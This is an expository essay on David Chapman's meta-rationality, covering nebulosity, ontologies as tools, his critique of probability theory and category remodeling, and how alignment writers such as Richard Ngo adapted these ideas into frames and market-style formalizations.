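# David Chapman's meta-rationality and its use in AI alignment research

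## Chapman's books and the terms he uses

David Chapman, who has a doctorate in artificial intelligence from MIT, writes about how people in technical work reason before they have settled which categories to describe a problem in. He calls skill at this meta-rationality. Most of his examples come from software, laboratory science and management. A few researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have taken up his ideas. Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they do not yet agree on its basic concepts, which questions matter, or what would count as evidence. For instance, two researchers can both study whether a model is "deceptive" while meaning different things by the word and accepting different tests for it.

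### Life and works

Chapman earned a first degree in mathematics before his doctorate, and later founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company. In the late 1980s he and a colleague, Phil Agre, tried to reform AI research from within. He writes in the *Appendix* to Meaningness that they had come to accept the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that the field had misunderstood everyday activity. His book from that period is *Vision, Instruction, and Action*.

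His later writing appears mostly on the web, in long books that he publishes a page at a time. *Meaningness*, the name of both his main site and a book on it, is about problems of meaning, purpose, ethics and the self. He planned the book in the mid-2000s, and part of it was online by December 2010, when he posted a reply in Meaningness' *Comments on “Nebulosity”*. *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, also on Meaningness, introduces meta-rationality to people who use formal methods at work. He began it in late 2017 and had put two of its five planned parts online by 2020. *Better without AI* (2023) is a call to action against what he terms moderate apocalypses, the harm that recent and near-future AI could do without any malevolent robots. He has continued to release draft chapters and essays on meta-rationality in a newsletter, where his *Meta-rationality* list has entries up to July 2026.

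### Four terms

In Meaningness' *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, Chapman gives some familiar words narrow senses. He uses "rationality" to mean systematic, formal methods of thinking and acting, and "system" to mean a set of rules that would fit in a printed book and that a person could consciously follow. Mathematical logic is very formal, a company's personnel policy is somewhat formal, and a to-do list is hardly formal at all. Rational methods also work with general classes. A rule that all employees "except Bertrand" must hand in timesheets by Thursday doesn't meet this condition, because it singles out one person. A rule that exempts anyone out of internet range does, even if Bertrand is exempt because he is on a dogsled at the South Pole.

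Chapman uses "rationalism" for any belief system that exaggerates the power of rationality, usually by promising a formal guarantee of correctness. He lists seven claims about rationality, from weakest to strongest. He accepts the first two, that being rational is better than being irrational and that systematic methods often work and should be used where they fit. He finds the third, that rationality is always good, too vague to judge. Rationalism starts at the fourth, that rationality is all anyone needs to think and act well. The fifth adds that there is a fixed criterion of rationality, the sixth that particular methods meet it, and the seventh that a single master method guarantees an optimal result. Chapman denies the last four claims, but he also rejects anti-rationalism, his term for denying either of the first two.

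Reasonableness is sensible thought and action that will probably succeed but follows no formal method, as when people make breakfast. In Chapman's view, it can handle situations that nobody has yet put into formal terms, which formal methods cannot do, so he does not regard it as a crude form of rationality. He cites a 2020 paper in which Igor Grossmann and colleagues found that ordinary speakers already use "reasonable" and "rational" to mark roughly this difference.

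Meta-rationality is informal reasoning about how to select, adapt, combine or create rational methods for a situation. Chapman says it is not formal rationality applied to itself, though the name suggests that. He also holds that nobody can avoid it, because no method suits every case and anyone who uses one has chosen it, even if only by repeating what they did last time. In *What they don’t teach you at STEM school*, on Meaningness, he complains that technical education trains people to work inside systems and mostly leaves out how to choose, change or invent them.

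### Choosing a web framework

In *Choosing a web framework, meta-rationally*, Chapman (2026) describes a decision he made in 2020 that illustrates all of these terms. A web framework is ready-made code that fetches a site's data, converts it and assembles the pages. His sites ran on a version of the Drupal framework that was no longer supported, and the new version was in effect a different product for large organizations.

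To choose a framework, Chapman started with a spreadsheet. It had a row for each of 71 features, which he marked MUST, SHOULD or MAY, and he planned a column for each candidate. In the fuller form of this method, one gives framework *j* a score *s*ᵢⱼ on each feature *i*, assigns each feature a weight *w*ᵢ, and picks the framework with the largest total Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢⱼ. This is rationality in Chapman's sense, and he likes it. He had once used a similar table to decide which car to buy.

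A rationalist about the spreadsheet would believe that it must pick out the best framework if it is filled in carefully enough. The sum is correct, but arithmetic cannot establish that the rows are the right ones or what "best" means for these sites. Chapman thinks "best" had no definite meaning there to discover.

Chapman had to use judgment to fill in even a single cell of the table. Some frameworks had a search feature that could find only exact matches to page titles, and he did not count this as site search. He doesn't label this step, but it fits his description of reasonableness in Meaningness' *The structure of The Eggplant*, where formal methods depend on informal interpretation to get from a messy situation to clear-cut terms and back.

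The meta-rational part began when Chapman saw that checking dozens of frameworks against 71 features would be an enormous job, and that many of the things he cared about were not features at all. Much of the work went into deciding what would count as a good choice. He drew up nine other criteria and eliminated any framework that failed one of them. They included wide use, a stable codebase, open source code and a "stable, functional social culture" among the developers. He argues that nobody can meaningfully rate that last criterion from 1 to 10, yet it mattered, and Drupal failed it after quarrels had driven key people away. A handful of frameworks survived, which he eventually narrowed to Django and Rails. He judged the two technically equal and chose Django for partly aesthetic reasons, which he also defends as practical.

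For an invented contrast in Meaningness' *Making meta-rationality available*, Chapman describes a software team that argues for two weeks over whether speed, stability or support should decide its choice of framework, until the leader picks one with a random number generator. Chapman sees this as a refusal to make the judgment, probably by someone who does not know that making such judgments is a skill.

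The Django story helps distinguish the terms, but it is weak evidence that meta-rational skill is useful, because Chapman judged his own choice. He reports that after much work he suspected Django was a mistake, but he stayed with it and now thinks he was right. He adds that a chatbot might now give good advice for a project this simple.

### Ontology and nebulosity

Chapman uses the word "ontology" for the set of categories, properties and relations in which someone describes a problem. The spreadsheet's ontology consisted of frameworks and features, and a framework either had a feature or lacked it. In *Rationalism's responses to trouble*, from Meaningness, Chapman argues that ontologies mostly cannot be true or false. His example is Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary encyclopedia, which sorts animals into categories such as those belonging to the Emperor, stray dogs, and those that have just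 broken a flower vase. The classification is terrible for any purpose one can think of, but no fact about animals contradicts it.

Chapman uses "nebulosity" to mean the lack of sharp boundaries in things themselves. The name comes from clouds, which thin out at the edges and can't be counted with confidence. *Clouds and eggplants*, in Meaningness, extends the point to a stainless steel ball: under enough magnification, some atoms at the surface are not clearly part of either the ball or its surroundings. Chapman distinguishes nebulosity from vagueness, where a statement's meaning is unclear, and from uncertainty, where someone lacks information.

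Chapman's standard example is an eggplant that has been in the refrigerator for a long time. Even if a cook knew everything about it, down to the state of each cell, the cook could still wonder whether it is an eggplant or has turned to mush. More measurements would not settle the question, because the cook already has them all. A probability would not help either, because assigning a 70 percent chance that it is an eggplant assumes there is a fact of the matter that the cook has not yet learned.

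On Meaningness, Chapman argues that better definitions never fully remove vagueness in practice. His example is whether eggplants are fruits. Botanists count them as fruits and cooks don't, so the word can be split into two senses. But the botanical sense then needs its own definition, such as "a seed-bearing structure that is part of a flowering plant", which also has problem cases. A seedless banana bears no seeds, a glass bottle of poppy seeds arguably does, and it isn't clear whether a picked eggplant is still part of a plant. Each repair to the definition adds more words that are themselves vague. Geneticists still do genetics without an agreed definition of a gene.

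He concludes that the problem is "in the territory, not in the map", which is a stronger claim than the example supports. Someone could accept everything about the cook and still attribute the indefiniteness to the word "eggplant", which people never tied to an exact set of objects. Chapman grants, for the sake of argument, that subatomic particles have completely definite properties. In that case, the remaining question is which particles to count as the eggplant. He also says that vagueness, uncertainty and nebulosity are in the end inseparable. His practical point does not depend on where the indefiniteness lies. More facts about the object will not answer the question, and finer definitions move the difficulty to other words.

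The answer usually depends on the purpose. The cook needs to know only whether the object will make a decent moussaka, not whether it is absolutely an eggplant, and that may depend on how badly the cook wants moussaka. On an unfinished page of Meaningness, Chapman therefore calls an ontology a tool and judges it by the activities it makes possible. The *Eggplant* takes its title from a dialogue that illustrates the same point, in a book by Fernando Flores and the computer scientist Terry Winograd. One speaker asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the other says yes, in the cells of the eggplant. That answer is useless to a thirsty person, but it could be an important warning in a laboratory where vapor from the eggplant might ruin a sample.

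Categories are still not a matter of taste, because an eggplant will not quench anyone's thirst, whatever they think about it. Chapman also does not believe that anyone could list every purpose in advance and write a precise category for each, since purposes and circumstances are endless. He points out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* already distinguishes 645 senses of "run".

### What LessWrong means by rationality

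Many of Chapman's readers come from LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning where much early discussion of AI alignment also took place. The forum uses "rationality" far more broadly than Chapman does. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009), its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. Probability theory and decision theory supply the formal standard. He adds that nobody can carry out the full mathematics on most real problems, so people also need a "whole further art" of overcoming bias and handling their own minds.

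By that definition, reasonableness and meta-rationality are parts of rationality whenever they work. "Rationality is not enough" is then nearly a contradiction, but in Chapman's vocabulary it is a substantive claim about formal methods. One reader complained about this at length in Meaningness' *Comments on “Interlude: Ontological remodeling”*, arguing that anyone from LessWrong who heard that categories are tools would say they already knew it or that it sounded useful. Chapman replied that he uses "rationalism" as philosophers and historians of ideas do. That is a fair defense of his use of that word, but the reader had also objected to his use of "rationality". In his definitions chapter, Chapman does concede that if rationality just means thinking and acting well, it is always good by definition.

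Yudkowsky and Chapman still disagree somewhat after their terms are clarified. Yudkowsky describes probability theory as the laws underlying rational belief, which apply equally to finding a bookcase and estimating the number of hairs on Caesar's head. Chapman thinks there is no such fixed criterion, and that probabilities handle only some kinds of uncertainty. But Yudkowsky's position in his essay is less rigid than the one Chapman attacks. He accepts that the exact rules are disputed in some cases, and he relies in those cases on the plainer aims of truth and "winning".

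### Where the ideas come from

In the same comment thread, Chapman calls himself "a popularizer" and says that others said nearly all of this decades ago, in "Heidegger-speak or Garfinkel-speak or Dzogchen-speak". Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher, described everyday life as skilled involvement with things that already have meaning for the people using them. Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the close empirical study of how people carry out ordinary activities, often using video recordings. Dzogchen is a branch of Tibetan Buddhism. In *Meaningness Podcast*, Chapman calls it in some sense the basis of nearly everything he writes.

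The *Appendix* adds sources closer to technical work. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed eminent cognitive scientists failing to operate a Xerox copier even with an AI system to guide them. She traced their trouble to the designers' assumptions about how people follow plans. Donald Schön watched professionals in five technical fields and found that much of their skill lay in turning messy situations into problems their formulas could handle. Chapman considers Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* the closest thing to a manual of meta-rationality.

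Chapman also credits Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whose account of paradigms gave rise to the term "pre-paradigmatic". As Chapman reads him, formal methods are adequate for normal science, where researchers share a working ontology. When that ontology breaks down, scientists have to compare, combine and invent alternatives, which requires a different kind of reasoning. The parallel with alignment research is looser than the shared vocabulary suggests, because Kuhn's crises occur in fields that once had a shared ontology, and a pre-paradigmatic field has not yet acquired one.

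## How categories are judged and changed

A formal method can go wrong before any calculation if its categories leave out something that matters. Chapman argues this most fully in his criticism of probability theory, which many of his readers regard as the standard for all reasoning under uncertainty.

### The small-world argument

Calculating with probabilities requires a set of possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. In a dice game, the rules define that set. Chapman argues in *The probability of green cheese*, on Meaningness, that nobody can write the full list outside games. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. An oar might be missing (he guesses 0.01), the rower might break an arm (0.001), or there might be electric eels. Adding more guesses like these will eventually push the total past 1.0, but stopping early will underestimate the chance of failure. Nobody would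 think of every possible mishap anyway.

The usual solution is to add one more entry, "something else happens", and treat the list as complete. Chapman calls this a small-world idealization, a term he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. He doesn't object to the practice itself, and he accepts that a regular rower's estimates may be good enough. But the idealization can fail without the calculation showing it.

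In Chapman's main example, an astronomer gets an urgent email from a colleague abroad about an odd explosion in a small lunar crater. The astronomer points a telescope at the crater. A spectrometer measures how bright the reflected light is at each wavelength, and software compares the result with a database of known materials. The software reports "green cheese, with probability 0.9837". Chapman admits he has no idea whether real spectrometry software works like this.

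The astronomer doesn't believe the report and thinks of explanations that the software did not account for. Someone cleaned the telescope that day, so a crumb from a cheese sandwich may have fallen onto a lens. That seems far more likely than cheese on the moon, but it would be a strange coincidence for the email to arrive the same evening. Then the astronomer realizes that it is April Fools' Day. Colleagues have probably altered the software and arranged the email, so cheese on the lens now looks as unlikely as cheese on the moon. Finally, the astronomer remembers a radio interview in which a spokesperson for the Chinese space agency promised Western scientists a "special surprise". Perhaps the agency has spread a thin film of cheese over the crater as a joke, and the report was correct.

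Taking more measurements would not have settled the matter. A thousand readings through the same crumb would all look like cheese.

A short calculation shows which part of this probability theory can handle. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an explanation *H*ᵢ after evidence *E* is

P(*H*ᵢ | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) P(*H*ᵢ) / Σⱼ P(*E* | *H*ⱼ) P(*H*ⱼ).

These numbers are illustrative and are not Chapman's. Suppose that cheese in the crater has a prior probability of one in a billion, and that ordinary rock has a one in 100 billion chance of producing this reading by accident. A crumb on the lens and a prank of exactly this kind each have a prior of one in 100,000. The cheese, the crumb and the prank would each be certain to produce the reading. The email is certain to arrive that night if there was a prank or a real event in the crater, and otherwise has a one in 1,000 chance of arriving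 then. The radio interview raises the prior for cheese in the crater to one in a million.

| Explanations listed | Evidence counted | Rock, misread | Cheese in crater | Crumb on lens | Prank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, cheese | Reading | 1% | 99% | not listed | not listed |
| Rock, cheese, crumb | Reading | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% | not listed |
| All four | Reading, email | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
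| All four | Reading, email, interview | under 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% | 91% |

The percentages closely match the astronomer's changes of mind, so probability theory works well for these explanations once they are listed. But the astronomer had to think of them, using knowledge about cleaners, calendars and space agencies. In the first row, which lacks them, the prior is suitably skeptical and the arithmetic is correct, yet cheese still comes out at 99 percent because the only listed alternative explains the reading even worse.

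A participant in a 2026 discussion on Meaningness describes studying the mortgage market closely and betting heavily against mortgage lenders before the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis came, but the government restricted short selling, the kind of trade the bet relied on. The trader had not anticipated the restriction, which was nearly ruinous.

### Bayesian replies

One Bayesian reply is to assign a probability to the "something else" entry, as a catch-all hypothesis. This works only if one can also estimate how probable the evidence would be under the catch-all. Suppose the astronomer lists only rock and cheese and reserves one chance in 10,000 for everything else. If "something else" would produce a cheese reading one time in ten, the probability of cheese in the crater falls to 0.01 percent. If it would do so one time in ten million, cheese stays at 98 percent. To choose between those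 figures, the astronomer needs some idea of what "something else" might be. This is why Chapman calls the catch-all "a probabilistic model of the entire rest of the universe". The catch-all can still be a useful warning, since anyone who takes it seriously has a reason to inspect the lens before announcing a discovery.

Another reply is model comparison. Chapman imagined DNA tests suggesting that one animal has two fathers, and claimed that probability theory could not be used to work out how this should change the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one. Brian Blais answers in *Probability Does Extend Logic* that one can write down two models, "one father" and "one or two fathers", and calculate the probability of each given the data. He is right that this is ordinary Bayesian practice. But he agrees with Chapman about where models come from, and writes that they "are not derived, but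 are created", as Einstein created general relativity.

A more ambitious Bayesian could avoid the list by using Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that assigns a prior probability to every computer program that might have generated the data. Because it leaves out no computable explanation, it resolves Chapman's objection in principle, at least if the world is computable, but no computer can carry it out.

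Chapman also argues, in Meaningness' *Probability theory does not extend logic*, that probability theory extends only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". He says it cannot by itself express relationships among several things, as predicate logic does with "for all" and "there exists". However, *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) gives a formal way to assign probabilities to sentences containing those terms. This weakens his claim about the mathematics but does not affect the small-world argument, because someone still has to choose the sentences.

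Some specialists share Chapman's view that Bayesian reasoning has limits. The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi argue that checking and revising models are crucial to good Bayesian statistics but fall outside the Bayesian theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses. In *Not Bayes*, the philosopher John Norton argues that any logic of induction assumes more about the world than consistency, so it applies only where those assumptions hold. He concludes that no single calculus, probabilistic or otherwise, works everywhere.

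Of six claims about probabilistic methods that Chapman lists on Meaningness, he accepts only the weakest, that they are extremely valuable in some situations. But he does not propose a rival formal system, and he thinks that when probability theory fails, the alternatives usually fail too. His view seems to have changed little by June 2026, when he returned to the subject with *Probability theory, understood meta-rationally*. In the subtitle, he tells readers to ask how and why to use the theory and whether another approach would be better. When a reader commented that probability is all one needs to model uncertainty mathematically, he replied that he would be more inclined to say "it's all you can get".

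### Operations on an ontology

When a formal method fits a situation badly, people can change the method's categories, but Chapman says in a draft chapter on his website Meaningness that it is far more common to change the world to fit the method. For example, a laboratory can buy a chemical at 99.99 percent purity instead of 99.44 percent, and an astronomer's spectrometer sits in a metal box so that its software doesn't have to account for stray crumbs.

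Chapman lists several ways to change categories that need work. One is to split a category, as chemists did when they realized that "substance" covered both compounds, which contain their elements in fixed proportions, and mixtures, whose ingredients can combine in any proportion. Another is to merge categories. Chapman considers it increasingly likely, though not established, that long covid, chronic Lyme disease and ME/CFS (a long-term illness that causes severe exhaustion) have similar causes. If they do, a treatment for one might work for the others. People may therefore have to consider a merger before they know whether it is right.

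A third option is to replace a binary distinction with a scale. Researchers used to think that a person either was or was not a psychopath. Chapman says they now see psychopathic thinking, feeling and acting as matters of degree, with many more people "somewhat psychopathic" than clearly psychopaths. He says this change has brought some hope of treatment.

Other operations deal with cases that fit no existing category. One can extend a category to cover them, or create a wastebasket category such as "miscellaneous". It is better to record the source of a chemical as "unknown" than to pick one of twelve approved suppliers arbitrarily. Later, when people understand the cases in a wastebasket better, they can move them to other categories and abolish the wastebasket. Chapman's example is neurasthenia, a once common diagnosis that doctors gave for complaints as different as bowel disease, high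 blood pressure and sexual frustration. Its meaning gradually narrowed to something like neurotic fatigue, and by his account it officially disappeared only in 2019.

Several of these changes make an ontology less precise, which fits Chapman's view that categories are tools. Two diagnoses that doctors treat identically may be a needless complication, even if the line between them is clear. The list does not cover when to split categories and when to merge them, which Chapman expects people to learn mostly from experience in their own fields.

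### HIV and AIDS

Before researchers knew what caused AIDS, they grouped it with many dissimilar conditions, only some of which involved viruses. Chapman considers it a major advance that they reclassified it as a disease caused by human T-cell lymphotropic viruses (HTLVs), which infect white blood cells called T cells. Researchers already knew of two HTLVs, so they named the AIDS virus HTLV-III.

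This turned out to be the wrong category. HIV does infect T cells, but it belongs to a different branch of the retroviruses. It also destroys the cells, while HTLV-I can make them multiply and cause leukemia. Chapman says the classification still helped significantly toward understanding and treating AIDS. He doesn't explain how in his list, but one likely reason is that it directed attention to retroviruses in T cells. Laboratories that worked on HTLVs already knew how to grow T cells and test for a retroviral enzyme, and both techniques also worked for HIV. The name itself probably helped less, since the French researchers who first isolated the virus in 1983 soon gave it their own name, LAV.

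Chapman (2026) explains in *How “HIV is the cause of AIDS” is true* that the categories that replaced HTLV-III are not simple either. He is almost perfectly certain that HIV is the cause of AIDS. But he says that "HIV" means various unrelated viruses that cause AIDS, and "AIDS" means various unrelated diseases that HIV causes. Substituting both definitions into "HIV is the cause of AIDS" leaves only the claim that various unrelated viruses cause various unrelated diseases.

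The official American definition of AIDS requires infection with HIV, plus either one of 27 listed infections or a severe shortage of certain T cells. Chapman counts twelve lineages of HIV, each descended from a monkey or ape virus that separately jumped to humans. He argues that medicine groups them together because they do similar harm to people. Whether a new virus counted as HIV would depend on how closely the harm it did resembled theirs, and he considers this a meta-rational judgment.

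The definitions are less circular than he suggests. "Unrelated" is too strong, because all twelve lineages come from a family of related viruses. A blood test can also detect HIV in someone with no symptoms, so identifying the virus does not require diagnosing AIDS first. His point about purpose still holds. Ancestry alone would not lead anyone to group these twelve lineages and leave out their close relatives in monkeys. People do so because they want to prevent and treat a fatal human disease.

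### The definition of "planet"

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be large enough for its own gravity to make it round, and dominate its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition. *Planetary alterity, solar cosmopolitics and the Parliament of Planets* notes that Pluto's orbit crosses Neptune's and that Pluto is not the largest body in its region.

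Chapman discusses the decision under the heading "Gerrymandering the solar system", and says the definition is widely understood to be "stupid and useless". A reader objected in the comments on Meaningness that the astronomers had behaved much as Chapman recommends. They knew that any boundary would be somewhat arbitrary, wanted to keep the word close to its old meaning, and needed a way to name newly discovered objects, so they picked a workable definition. The reader compared the result to a property line, which can settle disputes without marking a natural division in the land.

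The objection is a good one because a definition can be useless for explaining how planets form and still be useful to a committee that has to catalog them. If people should judge categories by purpose, they also have to decide whose purposes count, and Chapman's criterion doesn't settle that.

### Is remodeling a rational procedure?

Chapman writes that ontological remodeling "inherently cannot be done rationally, because rationality takes ontology as fixed". As stated, the claim follows almost entirely from his definition. If "rational" describes only formal methods that work within given categories, changing the categories is not rational, however carefully someone does it. He used the word more broadly in his earlier essay on probability and logic, where he thought it important to look for models "in a rational way", although formal rationality had nothing to offer.

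Chapman criticizes a similar move by his opponents. On Meaningness, he notes that some rationalists define "rational" as conforming to decision theory, which makes their theory of rationality complete by definition. He objects that most scientists and engineers don't use the word that way, but the same objection applies to his own definition. For example, *AIDS denialism in South Africa*, a thesis on science policy, examines whether it was rational to accept HIV as the sole cause of AIDS in 1984, and concludes that it was, although doing so sacrificed some explanatory power. The question makes sense in ordinary English, even though the scientists had only just settled on the categories involved.

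Every formal method starts from a description of the problem, and it cannot supply all the terms of that description itself. But this rules out less than Chapman's sentence suggests. Statisticians can test whether people's scores for a trait fall into two groups or spread along a scale, and the result can justify replacing a binary category with a scale. Peter de Blanc has proposed a formal way to carry an artificial agent's goals over from one ontology to another. Chapman could reply that someone still had to choose what to measure and which possibilities to compare. Even so, the procedure has remodeled one ontology while taking a larger one as fixed, so at least some remodeling can be formal.

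A separate, factual question is how much of the important work people do informally. Savage thought that choosing a small world might be "a matter of judgement and experience" with no complete set of principles behind it, and Gelman and Shalizi's account of statistical practice supports this view. Chapman's own examples are weaker evidence. He says he selected them arbitrarily, and he describes most of them in only a few sentences, with the benefit of hindsight. They show that categories changed and that the change helped, but seldom how anyone decided to make it. He says the discovery of the cause of AIDS, the case he examines most closely, relied extensively on rational methods, although he also considers meta-rationality to have been essential.

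Better evidence would come from watching people revise their categories, including people whose revisions fail. Chapman has called for research of roughly this kind. He thinks researchers in the social studies of science made a valuable start in the 1980s, before ideological quarrels nearly destroyed the field.

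## What alignment writers have taken from Chapman

Chapman's direct influence on alignment research is small, and most of it comes through Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. At least six texts on AI or neighboring subjects name Chapman, and there may be more, since much of this discussion takes place in forum threads. Ngo wrote four of the six, and in one of those he mentions Chapman only in the comments. The other two are a guest post about AI ethics and an essay about modeling software. Other alignment writers use some of Chapman's vocabulary, or have ideas like his without citing him.

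### Ngo's criticism of Bayesianism

In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), Ngo criticizes the view that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal that all good thinking approximates, though he does not object to Bayesian statistics. He argues that an idealized version of a process may be a different kind of thing from the process itself.

Ngo's example is Blockhead, an imaginary AI proposed by the philosopher Ned Block that consists of a gigantic lookup table. Suppose the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. Blockhead would act exactly like an ideal superintelligence for a million years, but nobody could learn how thinking works by studying it. Ngo says much the same of Solomonoff induction, which has to simulate every possible universe up to the moment when new evidence arrives.

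Ngo also invents a dialogue in which Alice tries to imitate an ideal Bayesian. She asks whether she should spend time on the possibility of evil demons, since an ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis. She also offers to calculate her probabilities to as many digits as possible, since an ideal Bayesian's are perfectly precise. Bob, the Bayesian, keeps telling her to use common sense. Ngo concludes that people rely mostly on intuition when they "apply" the ideal, and that good habits such as starting from base rates don't need the ideal to justify them.

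One commenter answered that engine designers should know about the Carnot engine, which sets the theoretical limit on efficiency, even though nobody can build one. Another had worked on a large company's spelling and grammar checker and recognized that its tangled code was combining a prior with evidence. The programmer investigated why two exponents that should have matched had different values, found that some of the test data was also in the training data, and improved the checker by fixing the problem. Bayesian theory clearly helped here, though the calculation it helped repair already had its categories in place.

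Ngo seems to have reached his position without relying on Chapman. After a commenter linked to Chapman's critiques, Ngo said he broadly agreed and wished he had remembered Chapman's work in time to "reference it and build on it". Another commenter thought Chapman's argument was stronger because it would apply even to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Ngo replied that parts of it depend on limited computation. Both are partly right, because unlimited computing power would largely remove the difficulty of listing every possible outcome but would not settle whether the cook's old eggplant still counts as an eggplant.

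The thread under the post, which Ngo originally called *Against bayesianism*, also contains his most direct remark about alignment. A reader quoted the conclusion of an older discussion with Chapman, that many people value LessWrong for its "simple, practical insights into reasoning" and may not need the Bayesian framework behind them. Ngo agreed, but said he had also been criticizing AI safety researchers who use mathematical models of near-ideal reasoning, for example to learn human preferences. He added that he didn't have time to critique their work thoroughly, so he left the claim that matters most for alignment less developed than his others.

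### Frames

In *Meta-rationality and frames* (2023), the first in a sequence of posts, Ngo says that he takes the term "meta-rationality" and "many key ideas" from Chapman's *In the Cells of the Eggplant*. According to Ngo, Chapman is broadly happy with Ngo's presentation of the subject, though they disagree on some things. Ngo also draws on philosophers of science, on machine learning and neuroscience, and on mathematical work by the alignment researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski.

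His main addition is the frame, which he defines roughly as a cluster of concepts, beliefs, habits, skills and values that tend to be active together. Environmentalism, Darwinism, stoicism and the advice to "move as fast as possible" are all frames. Frames can be narrow or broad. An engineer's concepts of voltage, current and resistance belong together within a larger body of knowledge about circuits, which itself belongs to the idea that the world works mechanistically.

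Ngo uses "meta-rationality" to mean the ability to deal well with several, possibly contradictory, frames that a person can't merge because of cognitive limits. His central example is the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which gave separate budgets to worldviews that prioritized different causes, such as animal welfare or AI risk, because it had no common scale for comparing grants across them. Staff could compare the expected value of two animal welfare grants, but they couldn't compare either with a grant on AI risk.

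Ngo changes Chapman's idea in two ways. Chapman focuses mostly on how people choose and adapt formal methods, while Ngo's frames include whole ideologies and personality traits. Ngo also attributes the need for meta-rationality to the limits of the mind, which play no part in Chapman's eggplant example.

### How frames differ from propositions and hypotheses

In *Frames in context* (2023), Ngo argues that a frame is usually only partly true, unlike a proposition such as "there is a red car in the garage", which is true or false, at least in principle. Darwin's original theory of evolution had gaps and mistakes, so calling it true would be inaccurate, but it was so much better than any rival that calling the whole theory false would be silly.

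Ngo also says that Bayesian hypotheses are mutually exclusive, while frames overlap. Someone might mostly trust both a physics frame, which suggests that weight loss is just calories in minus calories out, and a biology frame, which suggests that this is a poor model of real bodies. If that person gave each frame a probability of 0.9, the total would be 1.8, so the numbers could not be a probability distribution over frames.

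The overlap by itself is a weak objection. A Bayesian can replace the two frames with four exclusive cases: both are right, only physics is right, only biology is right, or neither is. Each frame can then have a probability of 0.9 without contradiction. The harder problem is what "right" means for a frame that is partly true and useful only in some settings.

Ngo has a better example of that problem, in which an economist and an environmentalist debate climate change. The economist accurately predicts the effects of many specific policies. The environmentalist makes a few large predictions, such as that current measures will not keep carbon dioxide below 450 parts per million, and considers most of the economist's figures irrelevant. Counting correct predictions would favor the economist, but this assumes the economist chose the right things to predict.

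Frames can also contain values. A religion makes claims about what exists and how to live, and people who stop believing in its god usually drop the moral rules specific to it. Ngo concludes that the factual and moral parts of a frame often rest on the same ontology, so it is hard to change one without the other.

### Frames as traders

Ngo's proposed formalization starts from Garrabrant induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims by running a simulated prediction market. Its traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares in claims. If a share pays 1 when its claim turns out to be true, a trader who buys it at price *p* gains 1 − *p* if the claim is true and loses *p* if it is false. A correct bet on a claim with a market probability of 90 percent therefore earns 0.1, while a correct bet on one at 10 percent earns 0.9. A trader can specialize in a few surprising predictions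 and ignore everything else, as the environmentalist does.

Ordinary Garrabrant traders bet only on whether statements are true. In a variant called Rational Inductive Agents, they bid on decisions. Ngo's "current best guess" combines both with a kind of voting. Traders would earn wealth by making good predictions and by influencing decisions, then spend it to determine which values the agent uses to judge its decisions. The market would be one agent's mind, and the traders would have no bodies or actions of their own.

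This is a sketch, and Ngo doesn't supply the equations that would join the parts. He later identified a problem with treating wealth as a measure of truth. If a mostly true theory's wealth were split among many near copies of it, each copy would be about as true as the original but much poorer. The market also doesn't explain how people invent good theories, the step Chapman cares about most, because it works through every program of a certain kind in order. Ngo acknowledges this gap in a later post of the sequence, which quotes Chapman on nebulosity. He complains there that Bayesians speak of "searching" for hypotheses as if someone had already written them all down, and says he wishes he had a recipe for finding new frames.

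### The reply from predictive processing

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit replied that Ngo was reinventing a known idea. According to predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience, the brain contains layers of models that constantly predict the signals coming from the layers below and adjust when the predictions fail. Kulveit says that frames are these hierarchical generative models. They overlap and compete, and they shape what people think they observe. For example, two people's models may both predict that the KGB will arrest someone, but the person who thinks Soviet communism is good sees a probable traitor, while the person who thinks it is a dictatorship sees a persecuted dissident.

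Kulveit also claims that these models need no separate mechanism for goals. In them, a goal is a fixed prediction about the future, such as "I will not be hungry in an hour", and the brain acts to make it come true. Ngo replied that someone stranded in a desert without food who really believed they would not be hungry in ten hours should infer that rescue was coming. Nobody reasons this way, so Ngo thinks the "prediction" is better described as a goal.

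Ngo's and Kulveit's views overlap. Ngo calls the generative models closely related to frames, and Kulveit accepts that people also reason explicitly in language on top of them. They disagree mainly about where to start. Kulveit prefers to start with the existing mathematics, but Ngo worries that this would leave out explicit reasoning in ways that are hard to notice. Ngo describes his aim as a "minimum viable epistemology" that would refute Bayesian rationalism and help people reason better about AI.

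Ngo admits that the more broadly frames are defined, the harder it is to say what meta-rationality leads anyone to expect or do. He left it to later posts to show that the idea fills a real gap. He planned a dozen posts but held back much of the sequence. When he eventually released the one on learning and inventing frames, he said he still broadly agreed with it but now tried to be much more precise and seldom used the word "frame".

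### From frames to models

Ngo's later criticism relies less on frames. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), he uses Chapman's word "nebulosity" and the dialogue about water in the eggplant to argue that truth comes in degrees. He then argues that people should judge whole models instead of separate propositions. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true. By definition, this implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its center, which sounds absurd because the Earth has mountains. The two claims are about equally accurate, but people tend to judge them by different standards. Ngo proposes saying that the distances are exactly equal in the spherical model, and then asking how well that model fits the Earth for a given purpose. It works well for astronomy but is useless for deciding where to ski.

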